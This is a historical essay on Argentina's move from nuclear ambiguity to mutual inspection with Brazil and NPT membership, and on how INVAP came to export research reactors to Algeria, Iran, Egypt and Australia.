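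The 1985 memorandum supports these recollections, which deserve some caution because the negotiators are proud of what they did. The memorandum's author wanted an arrangement with Brazil that Argentina could use to counter talk of a nuclear arms race. Spektor also found little sign that either country feared a bomb from the other, and by 1984 Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy.

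Argentina's response to awkward news from Brazil fits this finding. In September 1985 a Brazilian newspaper reported that the army minister favoured building a bomb, which he denied. Argentina's ambassador asked whether the two governments might use the episode to speed up a joint agreement. Argentina also learned unofficially of a deep shaft that looked suitable for a nuclear test at Cachimbo, a Brazilian air force site in the Amazon. Until 1990 the Brazilian government denied that the site existed, but Argentina went on cooperating.

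### From visits to binding inspection

Carlos Menem, a Peronist, succeeded Alfonsín in July 1989, and his first foreign trip was to Brazil. He inherited a nuclear policy that satisfied Argentina and Brazil but hardly anyone else. Other governments could not check what the two countries told each other. Carasales points out that even if the two began to inspect one another, outsiders could suspect them of colluding.

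Argentine and Brazilian officials heard this plainly in October 1989 at a conference in Montevideo organised by the Nuclear Control Institute, an American pressure group. Doyle (1999), in *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil*, reports that several people who knew the negotiations thought the conference had helped persuade officials that only international inspection of everything, not a purely bilateral system, would end the export restrictions.

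Fernando Collor de Mello became president of Brazil in March 1990. That year he had himself filmed throwing earth into the Cachimbo shaft, showing that he could overrule his armed forces, and his science minister said that the military had planned a bomb. Dunlap doubts that the plan had got far, because officials who inspected the site found water at the bottom of the shaft and no cabling.

On 28 November 1990 Menem and Collor agreed to set up a formal system of mutual inspection, to negotiate full-scope safeguards with the IAEA and to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco into force once its members had amended it. In the treaty of 18 July 1991 the two presidents renounced peaceful nuclear explosions and created the common accounting system and ABACC to run it. On 13 December they went to Vienna for the four-party agreement. Carasales says that this happened much sooner than anyone had expected.

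The idea of mutual inspection was by then 14 years old. Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, had toured South America in August 1977 and proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's plants. Argentine ministers showed some interest, but Brazil's foreign ministry immediately dismissed the idea.

### How ABACC counts uranium

ABACC has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Brazilians inspect Argentine plants and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, an arrangement Doyle calls "neighbors watching neighbors". Its designers modeled the agency on the European Atomic Energy Community's multinational inspectorate, but having each country inspect the other gives the work to the people with the most reason to be thorough.

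Each country first gives ABACC a description of its nuclear plants and a full inventory of its nuclear material. Inspectors then visit the plants to check the operators' records. The basic check is that the material there at the start, plus deliveries and minus shipments, equals what is there now.

For uranium, inspectors have to do this twice, once for the total weight and once for the uranium-235. Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. It ships 100 kilograms of fuel material enriched to 3.4%, containing 3.4 kilograms of uranium-235. The 900 kilograms left over should contain 3.7 kilograms, or about 0.41%. If the operator had secretly enriched some uranium to a higher level and removed it, the leftovers would contain too little uranium-235, even if he had replaced the missing weight with natural uranium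 from elsewhere and adjusted the records to match. Inspectors have to judge whether a shortfall is larger than their instruments' normal error.

The IAEA receives the accounts through ABACC, but its own inspectors take measurements and conclude independently whether any material is missing. The two agencies coordinate their visits so that plants don't have to go through everything twice. The IAEA's involvement addresses the worry that Argentina and Brazil might collude, because they would have to deceive a third party that neither controls. The system is less effective at finding undeclared plants, a gap the later Additional Protocol is meant to close.

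ABACC began work in July 1992 and at first inspected only the plants that the IAEA did not, including Pilcaniyeu. The main suppliers, the United States, Canada and Germany, kept their export controls while they waited for the IAEA to be fully involved, which happened when the four-party agreement took effect in March 1994.

The United States had trained many Argentine and Brazilian specialists in safeguards before ABACC existed, and its Department of Energy helped design the safeguards for Pilcaniyeu. An ABACC official said that without this help the two countries could not have started inspections so quickly. Much of the training took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Doyle heard it praised at a workshop that Los Alamos had co-hosted, so the praise may have been biased, but the quick start of inspections is documented.

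### Joining the treaties

The remaining steps were easier because Argentina had already accepted the inspections it had long resisted. In 1992 the members of the Treaty of Tlatelolco unanimously approved amendments that gave the IAEA a larger role in checking compliance. Argentina and Chile ratified the treaty on 18 January 1994, and Brazil brought it into force on 30 May. Argentina began following the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules in 1992 and joined the group in 1994.

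Hardly anyone expected Argentina to join the NPT as well. It had criticised the treaty for almost 30 years and, in Carasales's view, had by now accepted stricter obligations than the NPT contained. Brazil concluded from this that it had no need to join, and stayed out until 1998. Menem's government concluded that Argentina should join. Membership would place almost no further limits on its freedom of action, while staying out would leave it among the very few countries outside the treaty, most of which had pressing security reasons that Argentina could not claim.

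On 7 July 1994, Menem asked Congress to approve joining the NPT. The opposition parties voted against it, but the expected bitter debate never took place, and both chambers approved it unusually fast. A few months after joining, Argentina was among the most active supporters of extending the treaty indefinitely.

The NPT added little to what Argentina had already accepted, so its accession in February 1995 is a poor starting point for measuring rewards. Argentina made its main concessions in 1990 and 1991. A benefit it received in 1992 or 1994 could be a reward for them, even though it was still outside the NPT.

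### Nine reasons, and which of them mattered

Carasales gives nine reasons for the change, several of which concern the world outside South America. The end of the Cold War made nuclear weapons seem less important. Treaties against weapons of mass destruction multiplied, and the NPT gained so many members that staying out became awkward. Foreign pressure had made isolation increasingly damaging to Argentina, and the suppliers' restrictions made technology harder to buy. Menem also decided to align Argentina with the United States.

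The other reasons were regional and domestic. Ending the rivalry with Brazil meant neither country had to spend money merely to keep up with the other. Argentina could no longer afford to favour CNEA as it had since 1950. Alfonsín and Menem both took a personal interest in nuclear policy and led more stable governments than earlier civilian presidents had. They also gave the negotiations to the foreign ministry, whose diplomats knew how isolation was harming Argentina abroad.

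Carasales thinks the alignment with Washington mattered most. Once Menem had chosen it, he could hardly defy the United States on a subject it cared about so much. His foreign minister, Guido di Tella, explained the choice by saying that the United States was the main power in the world and the hemisphere, and Argentina's main creditor and investor. Carasales warns against exaggerating the effect of foreign pressure, and he does not think the shortage of money was decisive.

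The timing supports him. Money was already short in 1984, the suppliers' restrictions dated from the 1970s, and Alfonsín was as interested in nuclear policy as Menem, but none of this led to binding inspection before 1990. The new factors after 1989 were the end of the Cold War and a government that wanted close ties with Washington. The earlier conditions still mattered, because no Argentine president could have given up the nuclear weapons option without the understanding with Brazil, and a richer CNEA might have fought harder to keep inspectors out of its plants.

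The Los Alamos workshop of October 1998 brought together serving and former officials from Argentina, Brazil and the United States. Most of them thought that the United States had only limited direct influence, and that Argentina and Brazil had changed course because their own goals had changed. Their view can be reconciled with that of Carasales, who wrote a paper for the workshop. They were mostly judging what Washington did, while he was describing what Menem wanted from it. The United States could have had a great effect on an Argentine government that wanted its friendship, even if its earlier threats had achieved little.

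Workshop participants had mixed views of those threats. American diplomats had stopped other countries from supplying parts for the Ezeiza reprocessing plant, so Argentina could not finish it, and such delays made the programme harder to defend at home. But the restrictions had also backfired. Carter's law had led to Pilcaniyeu, and some participants suspected export controls had made the two countries less likely to join the treaties. Participants thought technical help and patient discussion had worked better. The American officials present had carried out some of that policy, so they were not neutral judges.

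### Did economic reform come first?

The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that economic policy is central to governments' decisions about nuclear weapons, which depend partly on what keeps their supporters loyal. A government that protects local industry from foreign competition can quarrel with foreign powers at little political risk, and may even gain from it. A government whose supporters depend on exports, foreign loans and investment has to reassure foreigners, and accepting inspection is a way to do so. Menem and Collor both began radical programmes of privatisation and free trade in 1990, the year they committed themselves to inspection.

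Sotomayor Velázquez (2010), in *Nuclear Logics in Latin America*, objects that the order of events is wrong. Nuclear cooperation began under the generals in 1980, long before either country opened its economy, and he argues that ABACC stimulated the regional common market rather than following from it. The objection is sound for the agreements of 1980 and 1985, which contained no inspections, but much weaker for the binding commitments, which came after the reforms had begun. He also misdates ABACC to 1990; the two countries created it in July 1991.

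Solingen and Spektor therefore explain different parts of the story. Argentina and Brazil first cooperated to resist inspection, under governments that wanted to protect their industries. Later governments, which wanted foreign money, used the trust built by that cooperation to accept inspection. Spektor himself reports that finance ministries in both countries had come to see the nuclear programmes as an obstacle to investment. Blinder and Hurtado, who regret the change that Solingen explains, also link the turn to free markets with the loss of interest in technological autonomy.

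Sotomayor Velázquez thinks the change is better explained by the presidents' need to control their armed forces. They moved nuclear policy from the military to the diplomats by making it a matter for international treaties, and they took away an argument for large defence budgets by turning an old rival into an ally. Menem had reason to worry, since parts of the army rebelled in the late 1980s and again in 1990. But this explanation fits Brazil better than Argentina, because each of Brazil's armed services had its own secret nuclear work, whereas Argentina's CNEA had been under a civilian president since 1983.

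### Was there a bargain?

Argentina and the United States had discussed an explicit exchange before. In November 1977 Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, accidentally left his briefing notes at the Brazilian foreign ministry, and Dunlap found the Brazilian foreign minister's furious analysis of them. According to the notes, Argentina would ratify the Treaty of Tlatelolco and accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and the United States would give it "significant assistance" with nuclear technology, though not with making heavy water. Argentina also offered to postpone its reprocessing plant if Brazil did the same. No agreement followed, and seven months later CNEA's leaders were discussing a secret enrichment plant. But the episode shows that even the junta was willing to discuss accepting full inspection in return for nuclear assistance.

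According to Doyle, Washington offered Argentina and Brazil supercomputers, nuclear safety equipment, environmental monitoring and satellite technology in late 1988 in return for further commitments. Later agreements gave both countries more access to technology, lifted some export restrictions and admitted them to the groups that set export rules. This is the best evidence for a bargain, and the timing fits, since the offer came before the commitments and most of the benefits came during or after them. However, the exchanges took place over several years, and no single document set out what each side owed the other.

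Argentina also made concessions for American goodwill that no nuclear treaty required. The largest was giving up the Cóndor II, a medium-range ballistic missile that the air force had begun after the Falklands defeat, with Egypt and Iraq as partners. Alfonsín kept supporting it after 1987, when the main Western powers agreed to restrict missile technology. Washington objected that Argentina might sell it to other countries and suspected that it could carry a nuclear warhead. Carasales says that nobody he dealt with in government ever considered giving it one. His denial is plausible, but a foreign government could not have been sure of it while Argentina had a missile under development and an enrichment plant closed to inspectors.

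Menem's government gave up the missile under American pressure. In August 1991 NASA agreed to help develop Argentina's first satellite. Doyle lists this among the benefits that accompanied the nuclear commitments, but it may also have been compensation for the missile. Argentina's designation as a major non-NATO ally of the United States is also hard to attribute to nuclear restraint alone. Carasales connects it to Menem's general alignment with the United States, including changed votes at the United Nations and support for the American intervention in Haiti. Nuclear restraint was probably necessary for the designation, but not sufficient.

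Membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group was more clearly a nuclear benefit. Argentina and Brazil had resented the group since its secret beginnings, and by the late 1970s they were trying either to join it or to weaken it. Argentina joined in 1994, after adopting the group's rules and accepting inspection. It had been one of the group's targets and could now help write the conditions for nuclear sales, which gave it standing and some commercial advantage.

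The gains in trade are harder to attribute to nuclear restraint. Participants in the Los Alamos workshop noted that annual trade between Argentina and Brazil rose from about $1 billion in 1985 to nearly $15 billion in 1998, and some thought this confirmed that nuclear ambiguity had held back growth. But the two countries had agreed in 1986 to phase out their trade barriers and later formed a common market, which would have increased trade regardless of their nuclear policies. Better nuclear relations may have made those agreements easier to reach.

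Argentina received less nuclear technology than its officials had expected, and Carasales called their hopes "overly optimistic". The United States supplied mostly training and equipment for inspection, along with cooperation on safety and help in converting research reactors to less enriched fuel. This help was useful, but it mainly made the programme safer and easier to monitor. Argentina was partly responsible for the disappointment, because by the 1990s its nuclear industry was so run down that it had little use for foreign technology.

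These accounts also don't mention any promise to buy Argentine reactors. Restraint helped Argentina commercially mainly by removing obstacles. Suppliers no longer had a reason to refuse it parts or fuel. INVAP would still have to win contracts, but its customers' governments no longer had to explain why they were dealing with a country outside the treaties.

### The costs at home

Alfonsín's government halved CNEA's budget in 1984, before Argentina accepted the inspections or joined the treaties. Many leaders of his Radical Party thought the nuclear programme too expensive for a country in economic crisis, and Blinder and Hurtado say that Argentina also had to reorganise the programme before creditors would renegotiate its foreign debt. By February 1985 INVAP was calling its situation critical, and CNEA had postponed the first production of enriched uranium at Pilcaniyeu until late 1986.

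The cuts therefore did not result from the treaties, though they made the treaties easier to accept. When the foreign ministry consulted CNEA about inspection, neither the commission nor the armed forces still had the influence to object. Menem considered privatising a large part of the programme. In these years Argentina also cancelled its reprocessing plant and reduced its enrichment work, neither of which the treaties required. A lack of money and foreign parts probably explains most of this.

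The nationalist objections were loudest at the beginning. The Peronists, then in opposition, described the 1984 cuts as the start of the programme's dismantling. One of their deputies said the United States and foreign banks would ease the debt only if Argentina gave up its nuclear plan. Ten years later a Peronist president took Argentina into the NPT, and the opposition voted against it. Some of the resistance clearly depended on who was in power, which may be why it never stopped the policy.

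INVAP suffered the most direct loss. It had a contract worth about $25 million to build two pilot plants in Iran, one to purify uranium and the other to make reactor fuel. In November 1991 the first shipment was ready to leave port when di Tella, at Washington's request, ordered the company to stop it. Iran belonged to the NPT, which Argentina had not yet joined, but the American government feared that Iran would use the equipment for weapons. INVAP lost the contract and eventually agreed to pay Iran about $5.5 million in compensation. Tomás Buch, one of its executives, said in 1994 that he did not know whether the company would recover.

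## 1985–2007: selling research reactors, from Algeria to Australia

INVAP recovered from the loss of its Iranian contract by selling research reactors. It had entered that business with a sale to Algeria in the mid-1980s, well before Argentina accepted full inspection. In May 1985, The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *N-reactor help* (1985) that Argentine experts would help Algeria build a reactor like RA-6, the training reactor at Bariloche. The two governments made a formal agreement in 1986. Algeria's president inaugurated the reactor, called NUR, in a suburb of Algiers on 3 April 1989, according to MEES's *Algeria Inaugurates Nuclear Research Reactor* (1989).

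NUR has a power of one megawatt, twice that of RA-6. INVAP's *NUR reactor in Algeria* describes an extra control panel where trainee operators practise on the working reactor under supervision. The reactor can make isotopes only in laboratory quantities, so Algeria was mainly buying a place to train nuclear engineers. Algeria seems to have been satisfied, since it much later signed an agreement with INVAP to modernise the reactor, according to the Argentine Foreign Ministry.

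Neither Argentina nor Algeria belonged to the NPT in 1989, so the only inspections were those that came with the sale. The IAEA's *Agreement of 23 February 1989* (1989), which Algeria signed less than six weeks before the reactor's inauguration, covers the reactor, the fuel Argentina supplied with it, and any plutonium the reactor makes. Inspectors could follow this material into another Algerian plant, but they had no right to look at anything else. This mattered because Algeria was also building a larger reactor with Chinese help, a project that became public only in 1991.

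NUR was a poor route to a bomb. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes up to about a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, and one like NUR, with more enriched fuel, makes much less. Even at the higher rate, a one-megawatt reactor running every day would need about 14 years to make five kilograms. The sale was therefore low-risk, and Argentina made it under the same partial safeguards it accepted for its own imports. Argentina's position outside the NPT did not prevent the sale.

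### New fuel for Tehran

The United States supplied Iran's five-megawatt research reactor in Tehran in 1967, and it ran on uranium enriched to 93%. After the 1979 revolution, Iran could no longer buy American fuel. In May 1987 it hired INVAP to convert the reactor to uranium enriched to just under 20%, which is much harder to use in a weapon.

The main difficulty in converting a reactor from 93% to 20% enriched fuel is space. The reactor still needs roughly the same amount of uranium-235, but each kilogram of it now comes with four kilograms of other uranium instead of about 75 grams. The fuel maker has to fit more than four times as much uranium into a core of about the same size without blocking the flow of cooling water. CNEA had learned to make this kind of fuel for its own reactors and for Peru.

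The IAEA's board approved Argentina's supply of uranium to Iran in September 1988. Under the IAEA's *Additional Supply Agreement of 9 December 1988* (1990), Argentina would send 115.8 kilograms of uranium in 80 fuel assemblies. Iran had joined the NPT, and its existing full-scope safeguards covered the new fuel. The agreement credits Argentina with a demonstrated commitment to preventing proliferation, although Argentina was still outside the NPT and kept its own enrichment plant closed to inspectors. Iran received the fuel in 1993.

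INVAP's other Iranian work, on the two pilot plants, ended when di Tella stopped the shipment. Accounts differ on its value. The figure of about $25 million covers the two plants. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Iran Charges Argentina Failed to Fulfill Nuclear Reactor Deal* puts the contract at $18 million, while the agency's later *Argentina to Pay Fine to Iran for Canceling Nuclear Contract* gives $48 million for a package that included the fuel conversion. Both reports date the stopped shipment to February 1992, three months later than other accounts do, and describe it as a small reactor, which is probably a mistake. They also say that Israel and the United States both pressed Argentina to stop it. Iran demanded $90 million in damages but settled for $5.5 million.

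The United States did not object to the conversion, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. Washington was considering what Argentina sold as well as who bought it. The new fuel for Tehran reduced Iran's use of bomb-grade uranium, while Iran would have learned from the pilot plants how to prepare uranium itself.

### A reactor for Egypt

INVAP built its first large reactor, ETRR-2, for Egypt. Ordóñez (2010), writing from inside the company, gives the dates in *Research Reactors in Argentina*. INVAP submitted its tender in February 1991, in a competition among five firms, and signed the contract in September 1992. Construction began in March 1993, and the reactor reached its full power of 22 megawatts on 11 March 1998. It makes isotopes, tests materials and provides neutrons for research. INVAP's *ETRR-2 Reactor in Egypt* also lists a room for an experimental cancer treatment that uses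 neutrons.

INVAP based the Egyptian reactor on the design of RA-9, an isotope reactor that Argentina had planned for the province of Córdoba but never built (Ordoñez 2023, *Reactores nucleares argentinos*). Argentina's domestic programme had thus paid for some of the work that made the export possible.

The sale was also more of a commercial success than the Peruvian one, because Egypt paid in cash, whereas Argentina had lent most of the money for the Peruvian sale. According to Ordóñez, ETRR-2 was, as of 1998, the largest turnkey industrial plant (one delivered complete and ready to run) that Argentina had ever exported for cash.

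The Egyptian contract is hard to call a reward for restraint. INVAP made its offer three months after Menem and Collor promised to accept full inspection, but before they signed anything binding. Argentina had signed the four-party agreement by the time Egypt signed the contract, but the agreement would not take effect for another 18 months. The promise may have reassured Egypt or the United States, but Egypt had belonged to the NPT since 1981 and would have had to place the reactor under safeguards whoever supplied it.

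Iran, like Egypt, belonged to the NPT, but INVAP was losing its Iranian contract in the same year that Egypt signed. The seller and its treaty position were the same in both cases, but Egypt was an American ally buying a reactor, while Iran was an adversary buying plants to prepare uranium and make fuel.

INVAP had also discussed selling Syria a five-megawatt research reactor. In July 1995, after Argentina had joined the NPT, a source in the Argentine foreign ministry denied that a sale was under way and cited a 1992 law that barred nuclear exports to countries without a cooperation treaty with Argentina, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *Argentina Denies Attempt to Sell Syria Nuclear Reactor* (1995). Di Tella then told the Israeli government that the sale would not go ahead if Israel objected. Within days, other Argentine officials said that talks would resume in August and had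 American support, which the US embassy would not confirm, according to the agency's *Argentina, in Reversal, Will Pursue Nuclear Talks with Syria*. Syria never got the reactor, although it had belonged to the NPT since 1969.

### How Australia chose INVAP

Unlike INVAP's earlier customers, Australia was a rich country that could buy from any supplier. The Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation (ANSTO) wanted to replace HIFAR, its ageing reactor at Lucas Heights in Sydney, and the government approved the plan in September 1997. A Senate committee later investigated the purchase, and *The Tendering Process*, a chapter of its 2001 report, is the best account of how ANSTO chose a supplier. Four of the committee's seven members came from opposition parties, and the committee was not convinced that Australia needed a new reactor, so it had no reason to favour INVAP.

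Eight companies responded when ANSTO advertised in 1998. Hitachi decided to support an American bidder, Skoda withdrew, and two American firms did not meet ANSTO's requirements for experience and finances. That left AECL of Canada, Siemens of Germany, Technicatome of France and INVAP. In April 1999 ANSTO staff and government officials visited eight reactors in six countries to question their operators. The only INVAP reactor they visited was ETRR-2, which had been at full power for barely a year.

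ANSTO then invited tenders, specifying what the reactor had to achieve and letting the bidders decide how. It opened the offers on 3 January 2000 and divided each among nine teams, six of which dealt with design and performance. More than 50 people took part. The teams scored each feature for performance, lowered the score if the bidder might not be able to deliver, and weighted it by the feature's importance. Only the financial team saw the prices. ANSTO also ran its own computer models of the reactor cores and went back to the bidders when its results differed from theirs. After up to six days of meetings with each bidder, it let them revise their prices, and in early May the team leaders compared the complete offers.

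Australia's scientists cared most about how many useful neutrons the reactor would deliver. In OPAL, the reactor INVAP built, heavy water surrounds a small core and keeps neutrons available outside it. Some pass through a very cold liquid, which slows them and gives them the longer wavelengths suited to studying large molecules. Tubes with reflective walls, called neutron guides, then carry them to instruments in a separate hall. A fault in any of these parts can leave users disappointed even if the core is good.

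INVAP's rivals agreed that ANSTO had run the tender competently but thought it had reached the wrong result. Technicatome had built cold sources and guides in France, while INVAP had never built either. Technicatome's project manager, Jean-Luc Minguet, told the senators that ANSTO had faulted the French offer mainly for "a lack of theoretical performance", and the company complained that ANSTO had compared proven equipment with calculations. Siemens made a similar objection. Tony Wood, a retired ANSTO engineer, said INVAP might be a good choice but was a risky one, because it had built only one reactor of the right size.

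INVAP conceded that ETRR-2 had no cold source or neutron guides, but said it would hire specialists to make them, including a Russian institute for the cold source and a Hungarian firm for the guides. ANSTO's auditors rejected the claim that past experience had been ignored, but they had checked only the procedure. On the engineering, they deferred to the technical teams, whom one auditor called "the experts."

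The doubts about the Egyptian reactor were more serious, because Technicatome claimed that it was still not fully commissioned. INVAP replied that its Egyptian customer had accepted the reactor in 1998 and, after another international tender, had chosen INVAP again in 1999 to build an isotope plant. An engineer from Australia's nuclear regulator visited Egypt and got the impression that INVAP had designed and built the reactor well, and that it ran less than it could because there was little demand. His visit is better evidence than either company's claims, but the Senate committee did not consider the matter settled. ANSTO had refused to give the committee the report of its own visit.

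Price is the hardest factor to judge, because the bids remained secret. Parliament of Australia's *The Contract*, the next chapter of the Senate report, records Siemens's view that only a heavily subsidised offer could meet all of ANSTO's requirements within its budget. ANSTO replied that all four bidders, including Siemens, had met the requirements within budget, and Technicatome thought the budget was tight but possible. INVAP did not benefit from a cheap currency, because Argentina still tied the peso to the US dollar. A low price may have helped INVAP, but Technicatome's account of its defeat suggests that the promised performance mattered more.

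### The contract

INVAP and its Australian partners signed the contract on 13 July 2000. ANSTO valued it at A$286.4 million in 1997 prices, or about $170 million at the July 2000 exchange rate. Ordóñez gives a higher figure of $200 million, but the Australian sum was to rise with inflation.

The terms placed most of the risk on INVAP. It had to deliver a working reactor for a fixed price, and ANSTO paid for each package of work in steps, when it was 35%, 70% and 100% complete. INVAP also gave security worth 10% of the price, or $20 million on a $200 million contract. This would fall to 5%, or $10 million, after the performance tests and remain for two years while ANSTO measured how reliably the reactor ran.

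ANSTO also wanted to know what would happen if INVAP ran out of money. The province of Río Negro, which owns the company, promised to support it, and the national government wrote that it would help INVAP get credit if necessary. These promises were less reliable than they seemed, because Argentina defaulted on its debt in December 2001, 17 months after the signing, and the peso soon lost about two-thirds of its value. The crisis probably hurt INVAP less than it hurt other Argentine companies because INVAP's main customer was paying from abroad.

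### The nuclear agreement and the quarrel over spent fuel

Australia chose INVAP before it had a nuclear cooperation agreement with Argentina. At a hearing recorded in the Joint Standing Committee on Treaties' *Treaties tabled on 7 and 21 August 2001* (2001), Barry Haase, a member of parliament, asked whether this was unusual. Bill Paterson of the foreign ministry replied that Australia would have done the same with any other supplier without an agreement. Australian policy required a treaty only before nuclear material was exported, and the reactor was an import.

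The two governments initialled the agreement in March 2001 and signed it that August. The Australian Government's *Agreement between Australia and the Argentine Republic concerning Cooperation in Peaceful Uses* (2001) explains the terms. Neither country may use what it receives from the other for explosives or any other military purpose, including submarine reactors. Each needs the other's consent before it enriches the other's uranium to 20% or more, reprocesses it or passes it to a third country. If IAEA safeguards ceased to apply, the two would have to arrange their own. The agreement also let Australian mining companies sell uranium to Argentina, although the Argentine market was worth only about $5 million a year.

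Article 12 caused the quarrel. ANSTO planned to send OPAL's spent fuel to France for reprocessing but wanted an alternative in case the French plant became unavailable. INVAP had therefore promised in its contract to arrange treatment of the fuel if ANSTO asked. In Article 12 the Argentine government backed that promise, and Australia agreed to take back all the waste. ANSTO expected about 20 cubic metres of it over the reactor's 40-year life.

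Argentina's constitution appeared to forbid accepting the spent fuel. Article 41, adopted in 1994, bans radioactive waste from entering the country. The Argentine government and its nuclear regulator argued that spent fuel was not waste if Argentina only treated it and sent the residue back. The local council for the Lucas Heights area of Sydney replied that this distinction made sense only for a country that could reprocess the fuel, and that Argentina could not. Greenpeace told the treaties committee in 2002 that the two governments were using the agreement to paper over the constitutional problem.

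The council had a strong point. Australia's foreign ministry insisted that Argentina could reprocess spent fuel, but Argentina had abandoned its reprocessing plant at Ezeiza in the 1990s. Argentina could perhaps have prepared the fuel for storage by other means, which the agreement allowed. Tim Robertson, a barrister for the council, also pointed out that in Argentina a treaty ranks above ordinary laws but below the constitution. An Argentine court could therefore have prevented the government from keeping its promise to Australia.

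The dispute then moved to a federal court in Buenos Aires, where opponents challenged the arrangement. Towns and environmental groups in Chile also worried about ships carrying the fuel past their coast. The Joint Standing Committee on Treaties, in *Four nuclear safeguards treaties tabled in August 2001* (2002), supported the agreement and left the constitutional question to the Argentine courts. Argentina's Senate approved it unanimously, but the lower house took longer, and the agreement came into force only in January 2005. ANSTO has sent OPAL's spent fuel to France rather than Argentina.

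The export brought Argentina's nuclear industry prestige, but it also led many Argentines to suspect that their country had won the order by offering to take a richer country's nuclear waste. A councillor in Sydney suspected the same. The offer is unlikely to have been the main reason Argentina won, because it was a backup and most of the tender's scoring concerned the reactor's design, performance and safety.

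### Full power, then ten months of repairs

INVAP was late, but not disastrously. The schedule in the Parliament of Australia's *The Tendering Process and Contract* had the reactor in full operation by December 2005, but it first reached full power on 3 November 2006. Prime Minister John Howard opened it in April 2007.

Three months later ANSTO shut the reactor down because staff had found that some of its fuel plates had slipped out of position. These thin plates contain uranium and are held side by side in a frame so that water can flow between them. A loose plate can obstruct the cooling water and overheat. INVAP and ANSTO had to change the fuel assemblies to keep the plates in place, and the regulator had to approve the new version. The reactor restarted in May 2008. ANSTO had closed HIFAR in January 2007, so it had to import medical isotopes during the shutdown.

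ANSTO had also discovered that ordinary water was leaking into the heavy water around the core. Ordinary water absorbs more neutrons, so the leak threatened the performance that ANSTO had chosen the design for. The leak was more a nuisance than a danger, and the reactor could run while engineers worked on it.

The shutdown partly vindicated INVAP's rivals. Technicatome had warned in 2000 that good performance at startup is different from reliable service, and models of neutrons in a core cannot show whether a fuel plate will stay in its frame. But the fault lay in the fuel, which Argentina had been making since the 1950s, rather than in the cold source or the guides, where INVAP had least experience. INVAP's reputation survived because the repair worked and OPAL became a productive reactor.

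### What the treaties added

Treaty membership helped INVAP first by making parts easier to buy. According to a licensing file of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, Honeywell applied to sell Argentina a $432,724 control system for its heavy-water plant at Arroyito. The US government supported the sale, citing Argentina's NPT membership and its duty to keep all its nuclear activities under safeguards. In 1977 American officials had been willing to offer Argentina nuclear assistance but had specifically excluded help with heavy water.

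Fuel became easier to obtain for the same reason from March 1994, when Argentina began to meet the condition in Carter's 1978 law. Argentina needed a foreign supply to export research reactors because its customers wanted fuel enriched to almost 20%, which it did not produce in useful amounts. It had earlier lost the fuel order for Peru's RP-10 because it lacked such a supply.

Paterson told the treaties committee that Australia could legally supply nuclear material only to states with full-scope safeguards, because it belonged to the NPT and the South Pacific nuclear-free zone treaty. If Argentina had still been refusing those safeguards, Australia could not have sent it OPAL's spent fuel, and INVAP would have had to find another country to take the fuel under its backup plan. ANSTO could still have bought the reactor, but INVAP's offer would have been weaker.

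Officials could also cite Argentina's treaty membership when asked about its past. Haase asked whether a future Argentine government might care less about its promises. Paterson acknowledged that Argentina had had "a suspect nuclear weapons program" under military rule, but said that the NPT now bound it and that Australia had no reason to expect a change. His answer is the clearest evidence that treaty membership reassured a buyer, but he gave it a year after the contract, while defending a decision that ANSTO had already made.

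Argentina's membership of the NPT allowed INVAP to compete for the Australian contract on equal terms, but it can't explain why INVAP beat the finalists from Canada, France and Germany, which were also members. INVAP won on the performance of its design, with ETRR-2 as evidence that it could build a large reactor, and perhaps on price. In the mid-1990s it had also offered a reactor to Thailand, which chose an American company instead.

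Australia probably would not have chosen INVAP, though, if Argentina had still been outside the treaties. In 2000 the only countries outside the NPT were Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan. The Australian government was already facing local protests, hostile senators and newspaper stories about INVAP's past customers. A seller that refused full inspection would have given opponents a much stronger argument, and ANSTO had three other qualified bidders.

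Argentina also lost some customers because of its restraint. From 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group sold reactors and fuel only to countries with full-scope safeguards. Argentina followed the same rule, so it could no longer have made a sale like the one to Algeria, where safeguards covered only a single reactor. The rule also prevented INVAP from selling a reactor to Cuba or India, where it had previously worked. These losses were small because few countries remained outside the NPT.

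Argentina lost the Iranian and Syrian sales for a different reason. Both countries belonged to the NPT, so Argentina was free to sell to them under safeguards, but Menem wanted good relations with Washington and, to a lesser extent, with Israel. A country could join the treaties without giving the United States a say over its customers, but Argentina did both. Rubén Beraja, a leader of Argentina's Jewish community, thought the cancelled Iranian contract could have given Iran a motive for the 1994 bombing of a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires, though this remains conjecture. Argentina accused Iran of involvement in the bombing.

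American objections depended on the customer's politics and could disappear when those politics changed. Libya gave up its secret weapons programme in 2003. Three years later, INVAP was working on a Libyan research reactor that was being converted under an American-led programme to remove bomb-grade fuel, according to a diplomatic cable that Scoop published as *Argentina's Role in Upgrading Libyan Nuclear Reactor*.

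### Two days of exports

The Australian contract was small beside Argentina's other exports. Six years and four months passed between the signing and full power, so a price of $200 million comes to about $32 million a year. Argentina exported goods worth about $26 billion in 2000 and $46 billion in 2006, with an average of about $34 billion a year from 2001 to 2006. OPAL's share was therefore:

$32 million ÷ $34 billion ≈ 0.09%

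This is slightly less than one dollar in every thousand. Argentina's exports earned as much as the whole contract in just over two days, on average. If we count only the four and a half years after Australia licensed construction in April 2002, the yearly figure rises to $44 million and the share to about 0.12%. Both percentages overstate what Argentina gained, because Australian builders and foreign specialists received part of the money.

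The Australian contract was large for INVAP, bringing in more in an average year than the two Iranian pilot plants would have earned in total. It also paid engineers whom Argentina might otherwise have lost during the economic crisis, and it let the company show future customers a modern reactor in a rich country with a strict regulator. Ordoñez forecast in 2023 that INVAP would earn between $1.2 billion and $3 billion from research reactors over the following ten years. Even the higher figure averages $300 million a year, less than half of one per cent of Argentina's exports in 2023.

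Argentina therefore gained mostly in reputation. At an event held by CARI, an Argentine foreign policy institute, one speaker called the Australian reactor a milestone in Argentina's political and technological history. In an article reposted by the Argentine blog Artepolítica, Rafael Grossi, then an Argentine diplomat, attributed it to a deliberate choice Argentina made after mastering enrichment in the 1980s, to concentrate on research reactors and their fuel instead of expanding enrichment to an industrial scale. He thought this had given the country "a clear niche and a growing capacity" in the nuclear market.

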